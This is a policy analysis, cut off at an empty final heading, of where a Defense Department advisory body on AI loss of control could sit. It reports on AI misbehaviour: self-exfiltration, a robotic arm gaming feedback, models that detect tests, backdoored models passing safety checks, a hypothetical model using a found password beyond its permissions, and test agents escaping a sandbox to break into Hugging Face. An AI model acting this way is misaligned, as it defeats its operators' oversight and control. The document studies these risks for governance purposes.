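# Where in the US Defense Department an AI alignment advisory body could sit

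## What the advisory body would do, and how the department is organised

The proposed AI alignment advisory body would be a group of outside scientists with security clearances who study the risk that advanced AI systems escape human control and advise the US Department of Defense about it. The group could not give orders, so its usefulness would depend on who reads its reports and what they can do. Four offices could plausibly house it: the office of the Secretary of Defense; the office of the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who is also the department's chief technology officer; the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research; and the department's AI office, which was called the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) until November 2026 and is now the Super Intelligence Office (SIO). The administration has called the department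 the Department of War since September 2025, and its documents use that name.

### Loss of control and alignment

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside what its operators authorised and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. For example, a model might copy itself from a military network to outside computers and keep running there. Caleb Withers and colleagues call this self-exfiltration in *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They write that once this happens, the operators lose most of their usual means of changing the model or shutting it down.

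Apollo Research says in *All Governances Papers* that decision-makers still lack a shared definition of the term that they can act on, even though it appears in texts such as California's Senate Bill 53, a US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. An advisory body would have to decide early which events the term covers.

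Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and operators intend, and also the research field that tries to achieve this. The CNAS paper describes a robotic arm that researchers trained to grasp objects, using feedback from people who watched through a camera. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, because this looked like a grasp to the people watching and the training rewarded it. The department's AI office defines alignment slightly differently in its lexicon, in terms of human preferences or values rather than intended goals. The department's AI strategy of January 2026 uses the word without defining it.

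Misalignment and loss of control are connected, but one can occur without the other. VentureBeat, summarising an action plan on catastrophic AI risks, describes loss of control as the result of a lack of alignment. Yet the operators of the misaligned robotic arm never lost control of it, because they could unplug it. An adversary who tampers with a well-aligned model can produce much the same behaviour as bad training, which is why CNAS recommends many of the same detection tools for both problems.

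### What the group would read and write

Much of the group's material would be classified. According to CNAS, whether a model could copy itself out of a network depends on its skill at cyber operations, whether it has an internet connection, whether it is isolated from machines it could copy itself to, and whether the defenders have matched their security to its abilities. Most of this information is in test reports and deployment plans, which outsiders without a clearance often cannot see for military systems.

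Suppose a cyber unit has tested a model inside a sealed network and now wants to connect it to the open internet, where it would be more useful. The advisory body would read the test results and the plan, and assess whether the results are evidence of how the model would behave with the new access. It would then write to an official who can delay the connection, narrow the model's permissions or order more tests. CNAS expects such requests to multiply, since each gain in capability makes wider access more valuable.

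Interpreting the results takes specialist knowledge, because a clean test can mislead. In some of Anthropic's misalignment tests, its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be undergoing a test, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the parts of the model associated with that awareness, it misbehaved more. In another experiment that CNAS describes, they trained models to behave normally until a trigger appeared. Those models passed standard safety evaluations, and the hidden behaviour survived further safety training. Evaluators can also sometimes detect an intention to deceive in the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. But if acquisition officials simply reject any model whose written reasoning looks bad, developers have an incentive to train the evidence away without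 fixing the problem.

Much of this evidence comes from staged scenarios, which critics have called unrealistic. CNAS partly accepts the criticism and adds that, as of March 2026, misbehaviour had been more severe in experiments than in deployed systems. But it argues that a failure in a contrived setting still limits what a developer can promise about an ordinary one. That seems right, but it leaves much to judgement, which the department would be asking the scientists to provide.

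The group might also receive incident records regularly. According to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*, the committee's defense bill of June 2026 included a programme to identify, track and analyse AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department. Without such a programme, the scientists would depend on each unit to report its own failures voluntarily.

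### Three legal forms

**A federal advisory committee** is a group with outside members that advises a government agency under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. Congress, the president or an agency head can create one. The agency writes a charter that sets the committee's remit, and a government employee designated by the agency approves its agenda, so its tasks come from the host office or from a statute. The agency can close meetings to the public when members discuss classified matters. The charter normally lapses after two years unless the agency renews it. An agency head can also end a committee they chose to create, but one that Congress ordered lasts as long as the law provides.

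A statute can both create an advisory committee and set the topics it covers. The Department of Commerce established the National AI Advisory Committee because the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 required it to, according to the Center for AI Policy's *NAIAC Public Comment* (2023). The act also listed the topics on which the committee would advise the president, including progress toward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match or outperform people across a very wide range of tasks. An agency head cannot remove a topic from that list.

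**A group under contract** would work through a federally funded research and development centre, a non-profit organisation that does research for a sponsoring agency under a long-term agreement. The sponsor creates the group by signing a contract or adding work to an existing one. It assigns work by agreeing to each study and paying for it, and can end the group by letting the contract run out. JASON, a group of academic scientists with security clearances who have written studies for the government since 1960, has worked this way.

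A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* argues that such centres should assess frontier models. It names MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, a centre of the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the companies whose models they would assess, which is an advantage over experts on loan from AI companies. However, the restrictions do not protect them from pressure by the sponsor, who pays for the studies and may be the official a study embarrasses.

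**An office of government employees** is the option least like a body of outside scientists, though the department could hire such scientists for fixed terms. Its head takes orders through the ordinary chain of command. The Secretary or the Deputy Secretary can create an office by memo, and Congress can create one by law. The AI office began this way, and reached full operation on 1 June 2022, about six months after Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced it (Demarest 2022, *Pentagon's AI, data office fully operational as leadership posts filled*).

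Employees have access, salaries and office space, but their unit can still be closed quickly if it exists only as an item in the budget. In 2025 the AI office eliminated its technology directorate, which had been allotted more than $340 million for fiscal year 2024. An official cited in MeriTalk's *DoD CDAO to Cut CTO Directorate in FY2026 Budget* said the loss would have minimal impact because the other directorates had their own technical staff. The same reasoning could be used to close an internal group on loss of control, since testers elsewhere in the department could claim to cover the subject.

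### Published proposals

The most detailed plan for a comparable body puts it outside the Defense Department. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a policy fellow's paper for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes enlarging the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department unit that evaluates AI models, into a "CAISI+" with 80 to 150 technical staff and a budget of $67 million to $155 million a year. CAISI+ would study risks including loss of human control. It would be much larger than a panel of advisers, and its staff would be government employees with their own secure computers, able to run evaluations themselves.

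Under the fellow's plan, a statute would make the centre's director the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council. The director could submit assessments for the president's daily intelligence brief, convene emergency meetings of the council's senior committees and contact the national security adviser directly. The plan lists the Defense Department only as one of several agencies to coordinate with. A warning about a military system would therefore reach the White House without passing through the officials who had deployed the system, but the centre would first need the department to share its classified test results.

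ControlAI, a campaign group, goes further and proposes that Congress turn the US AI Safety Institute, as the Commerce unit was then called, into an independent security and regulatory agency. CNAS more modestly proposes that the government clear experts in advance and keep them on standby, through existing contracts with AI developers, to mobilise quickly in a crisis. CNAS names no host for these experts and does not describe a standing advisory body. Its plan would also use people whose employers built the models, a conflict of interest that the research-centre proposal avoids.

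None of these plans chooses among the four defense offices. The Federation's fellow names the Commerce Department, ControlAI wants a new agency, CNAS leaves the matter open, and the research-centre proposal is about who would do the assessing. The case for one defense office over another therefore has to be based on how the department is organised.

### Who reports to whom

Secretary Pete Hegseth heads the department, and the Deputy Secretary traditionally manages it day to day. Emil Michael, the research undersecretary, advises Hegseth on technology and sends the Deputy Secretary quarterly summaries that include problems needing a decision. DARPA and the AI office sit below Michael. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* confirmed the AI office's position in November 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *Emil Michael's 6 Critical Tech Areas* (2026), Cameron Stanley,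 who runs the AI office, also leads applied AI, one of the six technology priorities Michael set.

| Possible host | Head of the office, December 2026 | Official between that head and the Secretary |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary's office | Pete Hegseth | None |
| Research undersecretary | Emil Michael | None, apart from the Deputy Secretary's role in daily management |
| DARPA | DARPA's director | Emil Michael |
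| AI office | Cameron Stanley | Emil Michael |

The AI office reported directly to the Deputy Secretary until 14 August 2025, when Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo that placed it under Michael with immediate effect. Feinberg also gave Michael 60 days to write an AI strategy and three months to recommend changes to the directive that sets out the office's powers, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it's 'demoting AI'*. CDAO (2025) said the move would speed up the department's use of AI. In Defense News' *Pentagon CTO says Defense Innovation Unit will remain independent* (2025), Michael explained the move by saying that a larger organisation could form bigger partnerships and spread the technology more easily.

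Former officials disagreed about the move. Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who led one of the office's predecessors, told Breaking Defense that removing direct access to top leaders signals to the force that AI is not a priority. Michael Horowitz, a former policy official at the department, called the move a demotion. Another former official, who asked for anonymity, thought it might be a good sign if it meant that AI had become ordinary business. All of them were talking about how fast the department would adopt AI, but Shanahan's point about access also applies to safety warnings, which must now go through one more official.

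Hegseth extended Michael's authority in a memo dated 9 January 2026, the Department of War's *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage*. The memo made Michael the department's sole chief technology officer and replaced three councils (the Defense Innovation Steering Group, the Defense Innovation Working Group and the CTO Council) with a CTO Action Group. Michael chairs the group and sets its agenda, so it would consider a finding about loss of control only if he put it on the agenda.

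The memo kept DARPA and the AI office under Michael, along with the department's test-resource and strategic-capital offices. It also gave him supervision of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings in commercial technology, and the Strategic Capabilities Office, which finds new military uses for existing systems. Michael is to review each of the six every year and judge it by its effect on warfighting advantage. That test would be awkward for a safety group, because its best results would be the accidents it prevented.

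The latest change affected only the AI office's name, and its programmes continued as before. On 13 November 2026, the department renamed it the Super Intelligence Office, following a presidential order on terminology (The Vanguard USA, *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). The new term covers the same technologies as the legal definition of AI. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate.

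### Four offices, two reporting lines

Three of the four possible hosts now answer to Emil Michael or are his own office. Choosing among these three would change the advisory body's neighbours, its budget and the kind of work it sees, but Michael would still be above it. A warning from a group inside DARPA would go to DARPA's director and then to Michael, and one from a group inside the AI office would go to Stanley and then to Michael. Only a group in the Secretary's office would have a reporting line that bypasses him. This count is an inference from the memos and describes formal routes. Michael can also take a warning to Hegseth, and Hegseth can ask anyone in the department for advice.

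The Secretary can have a team report directly to him whenever he wants. Hegseth has done this with the two leaders of Project Agincourt, the team setting up a new command for drones and other autonomous weapons, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. He or a successor can also withdraw such an arrangement. The DIU, for example, reported to the research chief when it began in 2015, to the Secretary from 2016, to the research chief again by 2018 and to the Secretary once more in 2023. Congress then wrote the direct line into the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024, so a Secretary can no longer remove it by memo. The unit's acting director was still reporting to Hegseth in October 2026, according to a source cited by Vincent (2026), in *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes 'leave of absence'*,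 even though Michael had gained supervision of the unit nine months earlier.

A statute could do the same for an advisory body, but it could not make the Secretary listen. In January 2026, Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI* judged that the DIU and the Strategic Capabilities Office, which has a statutory line to the Deputy Secretary, could on paper still try to go around Michael, but that Hegseth and Feinberg were unlikely to be sympathetic if they did.

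## Would a department told to adopt AI quickly act on a loss-of-control warning?

A reporting line to Hegseth or Michael would help the advisory body only if they were willing to delay a system because of the scientists' findings. Both men have committed to fielding AI fast. The evidence from 2026 suggests they would probably discount an early and uncertain warning. They would be more likely to act on a specific warning about a weapon or network that commanders rely on.

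### What Hegseth ordered in January 2026

On 9 January 2026, the day he extended Michael's authority, Hegseth signed the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. He wanted an "AI-first" force and ordered seven "pace-setting projects". One, Agent Network, develops AI agents to help commanders manage battles, from planning a campaign to striking a target. Another, GenAI.mil, gives the department's three million civilian and military staff access to commercial AI models. Each project has a single accountable leader, who had six months to arrange a first demonstration by its intended users.

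Hegseth told the AI office to arrange with vendors to have the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. Meeting this deadline is a primary criterion when the department buys models, so a company that wants more time for military testing is at a disadvantage.

The AI office also had to devise measures of how fast the seven projects deploy their systems and focus its monthly reports to the Deputy Secretary and Michael on them. It ranks a wider set of AI efforts by speed and impact. The department is to decide which AI capabilities to fund and which to retire mainly from data on how much people use each system and how it affects missions. Hegseth did not ask for a count of incidents, near misses or systems withdrawn for safety reasons.

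The undersecretary for acquisition had 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. A company that signs such a contract cannot forbid a use that the law allows.

Hegseth told Michael to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements not set by statute and escalate other obstacles for immediate resolution. The memo lists testing and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with data sharing, contracting, hiring and the approvals that software needs before it can run on military networks. In a speech at SpaceX's headquarters in Texas that month, Hegseth described a "SWAT team" in Michael's office with the same waiver power. He said the department now treats such barriers as operational risks, according to Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. On that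 view, an official must weigh the operational risk of a safety hold against the risk the hold is meant to reduce.

Delaying AI adoption can lead to deaths. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary, argued in 2021 that AI could eventually reduce civilian deaths by identifying targets better than people do. The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'* reports that he cited an analysis of civilian casualties caused by US forces in Afghanistan, in which roughly half of the casualties examined resulted from misidentification. An advisory body would have to consider the deaths that delay could cause when it recommends more tests.

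### Two readings of "imperfect alignment"

In a paragraph headed "Speed Wins", Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". "Alignment" could plausibly mean two things here.

The Secretary may have meant the alignment of AI systems. The memo is about AI, and "alignment" has this sense throughout the field and in the AI office's own lexicon. People also talk about the risks of misalignment much more often for AI than for offices. If so, he has accepted in advance that the department will sometimes field misaligned models.

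But Hegseth may have meant agreement among offices and processes. The surrounding sentences are about learning speed, cycle times and adoption rates. Officials commonly use "alignment" to mean getting plans, budgets and offices to agree before anyone acts. The word appears in two other forms in the memo, both with this administrative sense. Hegseth calls his direction "aligned with" the president's AI Action Plan, and he orders the AI office to make sure existing AI guidance "aligns with" the memo. He also prefers small competing teams to central planning. On this reading, he is telling project leaders to start before every office has agreed.

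Hegseth's memo does not make clear whether "alignment" means agreement among offices or the alignment of AI systems, though its other uses of the word slightly favour the first reading. The difference matters less than it seems for an official with a safety warning. If Hegseth meant offices, a project need not wait for a safety reviewer's approval. If he meant AI systems, the official can still argue that "imperfect" does not cover a model that copies itself out of a military network. Hegseth could clarify this in one sentence, and an advisory body in his own office would be best placed to ask him to do so.

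### What it costs an official to pass on a warning

Suppose the advisory body reviews tests of a new model that a battle-management project wants to use. In a few runs, the model found a password and used it to reach files outside its permissions. The scientists recommend four more weeks of testing. The steps in this hypothetical case follow from Hegseth's orders.

1. The project leader has to decide whether to hold the model back beyond the 30-day target. The target is public inside the department, and other projects may meet it with the same model.
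2. If the leader waits, the next monthly report to the Deputy Secretary and Michael contains a worse figure for deployment speed. It contains nothing about the accident that the delay may have prevented.
3. The leader could instead field the model on time with narrower permissions. It would then be less useful, people would probably use it less, and low usage would weaken the project's claim to money.
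4. The leader might hope that the vendor will insist on a limit. Under "any lawful use" terms the vendor cannot forbid the use, so the leader has to take the decision, and any blame for the delay, alone.
5. A colleague who wants the model sooner can take the hold to the Barrier Removal Board. The leader then has to defend a finding from a few test runs before a board that exists to remove delays.

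An official who foresees all this has reason to soften the warning or wait for stronger evidence before passing it on. Immediate superiors add to the pressure. One official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that staff must run a product through AI at least once before bringing it to the official's office. That rule concerns everyday office work, where little can go wrong, but it suggests what managers reward.

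But some of Hegseth's orders make the department more likely to act on a warning. They make a single leader accountable, and that leader will find it hard to blame anyone else if a system escapes control after a written warning. Hegseth also wants systems built from parts that can be replaced quickly, which would make it easier to remove a faulty model. If the department can install a new model within 30 days, it can also install a corrected one in that time.

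### Why the board can waive a memo but not a statute

A Secretary can reverse a memo but not a statute, as with the DIU's reporting line. He can also let others suspend the department's own rules, as Hegseth did when he gave the Barrier Removal Board its powers. He can waive a statutory requirement only if the statute allows him to.

If Hegseth wrote a memo requiring the advisory body to review every model before it gets internet access, the board could drop the review for one project at its next monthly meeting without having to tell anyone outside the department. If Congress put the same requirement into the annual defense authorization act, the board could only pass its complaint upward. The department would then have to complete the review, use a waiver the act provides, or ask Congress to change the law. Officials could still ignore the law, but they would risk hearings, budget cuts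 and possibly a lawsuit.

The strongest legal requirement would mandate a review, name the official who must answer it in writing, and set a minimum staff for the office conducting it. A law that only creates a committee, such as the section of the fiscal year 2026 act requiring the AI Futures Steering Committee, does not make any project wait for the committee's opinion. Even if a law requires a review, officials may still be free to ignore its advice. Legal protection for an office also does not fix its size. Hegseth cut the staff of the department's operational test office in 2025, although Congress had created that office by statute.

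### What officials said about slowing down

In September 2026, two senior officials rejected calls for slower AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued on 12 September that companies must improve their models more slowly, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed him. Stanley, who runs the AI office, responded on 23 September, hours before Chinese leader Xi Jinping arrived for talks. He acknowledged that any technology brings risks but said "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", MeriTalk reported. He added that up to two million people a week were using GenAI.mil, and that perhaps 80,000 people in the department had used AI before it was introduced.

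Air Force Secretary Troy Meink took a similar position in remarks to Politico, relayed by the Hungarian newspaper Népszava. He said that winning the AI race is probably one of the country's most important military and economic tasks, and that the country must not lose. Around the end of the month, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, Financial Express reported.

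Stanley's view matters because a body inside the AI office would report to him. But he and Meink were responding to a proposal that the whole industry slow down, and neither was looking at test results for a particular system. An official who rejects a national slowdown can still ground one faulty aircraft. Their remarks do indicate that a warning would face the objection that China will not wait. The advisory body would therefore have more success proposing a narrow fix with an end date than an open-ended pause.

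Michael had voiced a safety concern of his own in June, before the AI break-ins of that summer. He was worried about models that work as "cyber weapons", such as Anthropic's Mythos, and said the companies have a responsibility to be careful (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). A model that could become a weapon is a different problem from one that acts against its operators. He also placed the duty on the companies, although the department decides what access a model gets on its own networks.

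### The dispute with Anthropic

The department's best-known dispute with a company that limited military AI partly on safety grounds is with Anthropic. The department began using Anthropic's Claude models in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers. In September 2025 it insisted that the models be available for "all lawful uses", according to the company's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic's restrictions originally filled 25 pages, but the company gave up all but two of them, according to Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, which cites the New York Times. The remaining two barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons.

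Hegseth refused these terms. On 27 February 2026 he and President Trump announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On 3 March he formally declared the company a supply-chain risk under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which lets agencies exclude suppliers who might sabotage or manipulate their technology. The department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove all Anthropic products and barred contractors from using them in defense work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The department also designated the company under a second procurement law.

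Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts and got opposite results. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's action and said the department could "just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command. The judge called the designation "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" (Albergotti, 2026, *Pentagon AI architect on the future of warfare*). On 27 August, the same court struck down the designation under the second law. That law covers only an adversary's sabotage or subversion, and the judge found that Anthropic had enforced its contract terms in good faith. The ruling again described the designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*).

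The D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic had trained restrictions into Claude, which counts as manipulating a product under the supply-chain act. The majority accepted that the company may have "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not on its reasons, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now designate any contractor who enforces a restriction it dislikes, even a lawful one applied in good faith.

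| Law used for the designation | Court | Ruling in 2026 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Federal district court, Northern California | Struck down, 27 August | Permanent injunction against the designation |
| 41 U.S.C. 4713 (the supply-chain security act) | D.C. Circuit | Upheld 2–1, 25 September | Designation in force; request for a rehearing undecided |

The ban therefore still applies to defense contracts (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government urged the judges on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*) thinks the full court will probably agree to Anthropic's request, because it has reversed rulings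 in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The department's quarrel with Anthropic was mainly about who decides how the military uses a product it has bought, so it doesn't show that the department punishes people who warn it about AI. Anthropic could refuse to supply Claude for certain uses. The advisory body would have no product to withhold and no veto, so the department's main objection to Anthropic would not apply to it.

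The courts also disagreed about the department's motive. The D.C. Circuit majority saw no connection between the company's public advocacy on AI safety and its exclusion, noting that the department had kept trying to do business with the company through years of such advocacy. The California judge found that the department had retaliated against the company for its criticism. Outside scientists who publish their concerns have more to fear if the California judge is right.

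Anthropic's position included a technical claim by Amodei that today's most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. An advisory body might report the same thing after testing a system. But Amodei's claim came with a refusal to sell, so nobody can tell how the department would have received it as a test result.

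The ruling could still make warnings scarcer. National Law Review's analysis of the ban points out that under the majority's reading, a developer who can push software updates is a potential supply-chain risk, because an update might "manipulate" the application. A vendor who discovers dangerous behaviour in a deployed military model therefore has a legal reason to hesitate before patching it. The advisory body could give vendors a cleared group to tell first, if the department agreed to treat such reports as help.

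The ban also suggests how long it takes to remove a model when the Secretary wants it gone. According to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), US Central Command had used Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. Vincent reported that on 10 September, six months after the designation, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other vendors. In mid-July, the Air Force told contractors to remove Anthropic products from weapons and control software by 1 September, but about a month later it said they didn't need to do so immediately. The National Security Agency kept testing Mythos because its officials thought flaws in military networks would be much harder to find without it.

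Acting on a loss-of-control warning about a widely used model would involve the same engineering work and requests for exceptions. Michael has concluded that depending on one company's model was a mistake and that the department needs several. If the department can switch between them, officials will find it easier to act on a warning about any one of them.

### Why commanders might listen

Commanders have their own reasons to want systems that obey, since a drone that departs from its orders can kill friendly troops or start an unauthorised fight. Existing department policy reflects this. Autonomous weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and military AI is supposed to be governable, The Western Journal notes. The department's 2020 ethical principles for AI define "governable" to include the ability to switch off a system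 that behaves in unintended ways, which comes close to a requirement to prevent loss of control. However, this is policy, not statute, and Hegseth has ordered the AI office to bring all AI guidance into line with his strategy.

The department's case against Anthropic rested on a similar worry. According to Katsas, officials reasonably feared that the company might alter Claude to stop it from carrying out national-security tasks. A misaligned model might also fail to do what a commander told it, though because of its training rather than a vendor's policy. The advisory body could present its findings in these terms. Even Hegseth's new definition of "responsible AI" leaves room for this, since he wants truthful systems "employed securely and within the laws".

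### The nuclear weapons precedent, 1974 to 1990

The department has accepted expensive safety changes to weapons before, although it took years. Eric Schlosser tells much of the story in *Command and Control* (2013), a history of nuclear weapon accidents.

In 1968 the department required that a weapon in an accident, such as a crash or fire, have less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear explosion. Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of US nuclear weapons, came to doubt that many older bombs met this standard. In a fire, a circuit board can char and start to conduct electricity along unintended paths, and the current might reach the detonators. Sandia's remedy combined a "strong link" and a "weak link". The strong link blocks electricity from the firing system until it receives a unique signal. The weak link fails early in a fire, which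 disables the weapon before the heat can destroy the strong link.

On 15 November 1974, Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, wrote to Major General Ernest Graves at the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built the weapons. Fowler warned that most of the bombs then carried by aircraft did not meet modern safety requirements and urged the government to modify them or restrict their use. Robert Peurifoy, the Sandia manager behind the letter, kept pressing for these changes for about the next 15 years.

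The department accepted the new safety devices in new weapons, and the first weapons with them entered the stockpile in 1977. It was much slower to modify older weapons. The services preferred to spend the money on new ones, and some officers feared that additional safety parts might stop a bomb from working when needed. Bombers therefore stayed on alert with the older designs. On 15 September 1980, a B-52 carrying nuclear weapons caught fire at Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota, and only the wind kept the flames away from the weapons. Roger Batzel, the director of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, told senators in 1988 that a different wind could have led to contamination that was in one respect worse than Chernobyl's.

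The decisive steps came in 1990, when the directors of the three nuclear weapons laboratories urged Congress to have an older missile, the SRAM-A, taken off bombers on alert. The Washington Post published the concerns in May, and Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered the missile off those aircraft in June, about fifteen and a half years after Fowler's letter. In December, a panel appointed by the House Armed Services Committee and led by the physicist Sidney Drell reported that only slightly more than half of the stockpile had the modern detonation safety system. The panel recommended upgrading or retiring the rest. President George H. W. Bush took all bombers off alert in September 1991.

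Sandia's basic argument had changed little since 1974. But by 1990 the laboratory directors had taken it to Congress, newspapers had printed it, and the end of the Cold War had made bombers on alert less valuable. Even then the department did not accept every recommendation. The Drell panel was also concerned about the explosive in the Navy's newest Trident warhead, which sits close to the missile's rocket fuel, but the Navy kept that explosive.

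Peurifoy and his colleagues had two advantages that AI scientists would lack. They worked for a laboratory under the Atomic Energy Commission and later the Energy Department, so the defense officials who disliked their warnings could not close their group. A body in any of the four defense offices would be less protected from closure. Peurifoy's group could also compare a bomb's accident risk with an agreed limit, but nobody has set an acceptable probability that a military AI agent will leave its network.

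The timescales also differ. A warning that took fifteen years to be accepted would be useless for a model that the department replaces within months. But frequent replacement gives officials many chances to make changes cheaply, while the old bombs stayed in service for decades and were expensive to refit.

### How the department responded to two AI failures in 2026

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst at Special Operations Command had given a chatbot classified signals intelligence and open-source information, including details of the ship's manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo.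 The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and found the error.

The chatbot did what the analyst asked and people acted on its false answer, so this was not loss of control, but it is still useful evidence of how the department reacts to an AI failure. *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, in The Indian Express, reports that neither the Pentagon nor the command responded to CNN's questions. The Western Journal attributes an account of the episode to the department, which is hard to reconcile with that silence. Analysts and officials told CNN that no single set of guidelines governs how the military and the intelligence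 agencies use AI. Some intelligence officials said that rapid adoption pressures analysts to produce reports faster. No inquiry or new rule has become public.

The department investigates at least some AI-related disasters. Its investigators examined the 28 February strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed 157 people, according to United Nations investigators. Bloomberg reported that the department's investigators found several contributing causes, including outdated intelligence, flawed imagery and too much reliance on the AI-enabled Maven system. An advisory body could use findings like these, but they came after the deaths, and acting on a loss-of-control warning would mean acting before any accident.

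In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test escaped their sealed environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online library where developers share models and data. They did this to complete a task they could not otherwise solve, according to Népszava. This incident was much closer to the danger the advisory body would study. The best-documented official response came from the White House, which was working with AI companies on secret safety measures by early August (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). Lawmakers criticised the administration's approach as ad hoc.

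The Defense Department did not publicly change course. It continued to move classified work from Anthropic to other vendors, and in September Michael praised the newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT that troops were using in Maven. Those versions were not necessarily the ones that had broken into Hugging Face, and the department may have tightened its controls without announcing it. Senator Richard Blumenthal told Politico that a runaway AI could endanger the Pentagon as much as any other organisation, and that the Pentagon is very good at assessing risks but had so far avoided this responsibility.

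## In the Secretary's office

An advisory body in the Secretary's office would bypass Michael and report to the Secretary and Deputy Secretary, who can give orders to every service and agency in the department. But it would depend heavily on the Secretary's goodwill. In 2025 Hegseth closed an office that advised the Secretary directly, dismissed the members of his policy advisory board, and cut about three quarters of the civilian posts in the department's independent weapons testing office.

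### What the Secretary and his deputy can order

As Secretary, Hegseth has authority over all the department's activities, according to the Office of the Secretary of War's *Department of Defense Key Officials* (2026), an official record of senior posts. He also stands in the chain of command between the president and the commanders who run military operations, so he can order a commander in the Pacific to disconnect a system. Michael can change a research programme and Stanley can withdraw an AI tool that his office supplies, but neither can give a commander that order.

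Suppose the scientists find a fault in a model that the Air Force uses to plan missions, intelligence analysts use to write reports, and a contractor is building into a drone. Research officials know how the model behaved in tests, acquisition officials know which contracts include it, and commanders know which networks it can reach. The Secretary's office can demand all this information and order a single response, while a lower office would have to persuade the others to cooperate.

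As the department's day-to-day manager, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg would probably read most of the group's reports. He can also waive the approval process for autonomous weapons to meet an urgent military need, according to *The NDAA*, a legal analysis of the annual defense act (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). Without a waiver, department policy requires several senior officials to approve such a weapon before formal development and again before its use in operations. The department must now notify the congressional defense committees of each waiver within 30 days, with the reasons and the expected duration. Scientists in the same office could review a waiver request before Feinberg signed it.

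Feinberg also hears complaints about delay. Lopez reported that Michael's barrier-removal team can take obstacles to the Deputy Secretary. Feinberg could therefore receive, in the same week, the scientists' request to hold a system back and the project leader's request to release it. He could then compare the two, provided he did not treat the safety hold as one more obstacle.

The scientists would also have to compete for the Secretary's attention with the department's six undersecretaries, three service secretaries and military commanders. The Secretary could easily put off an uncertain finding about a model's behaviour to deal with a war or a budget dispute.

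### The AI Futures Steering Committee

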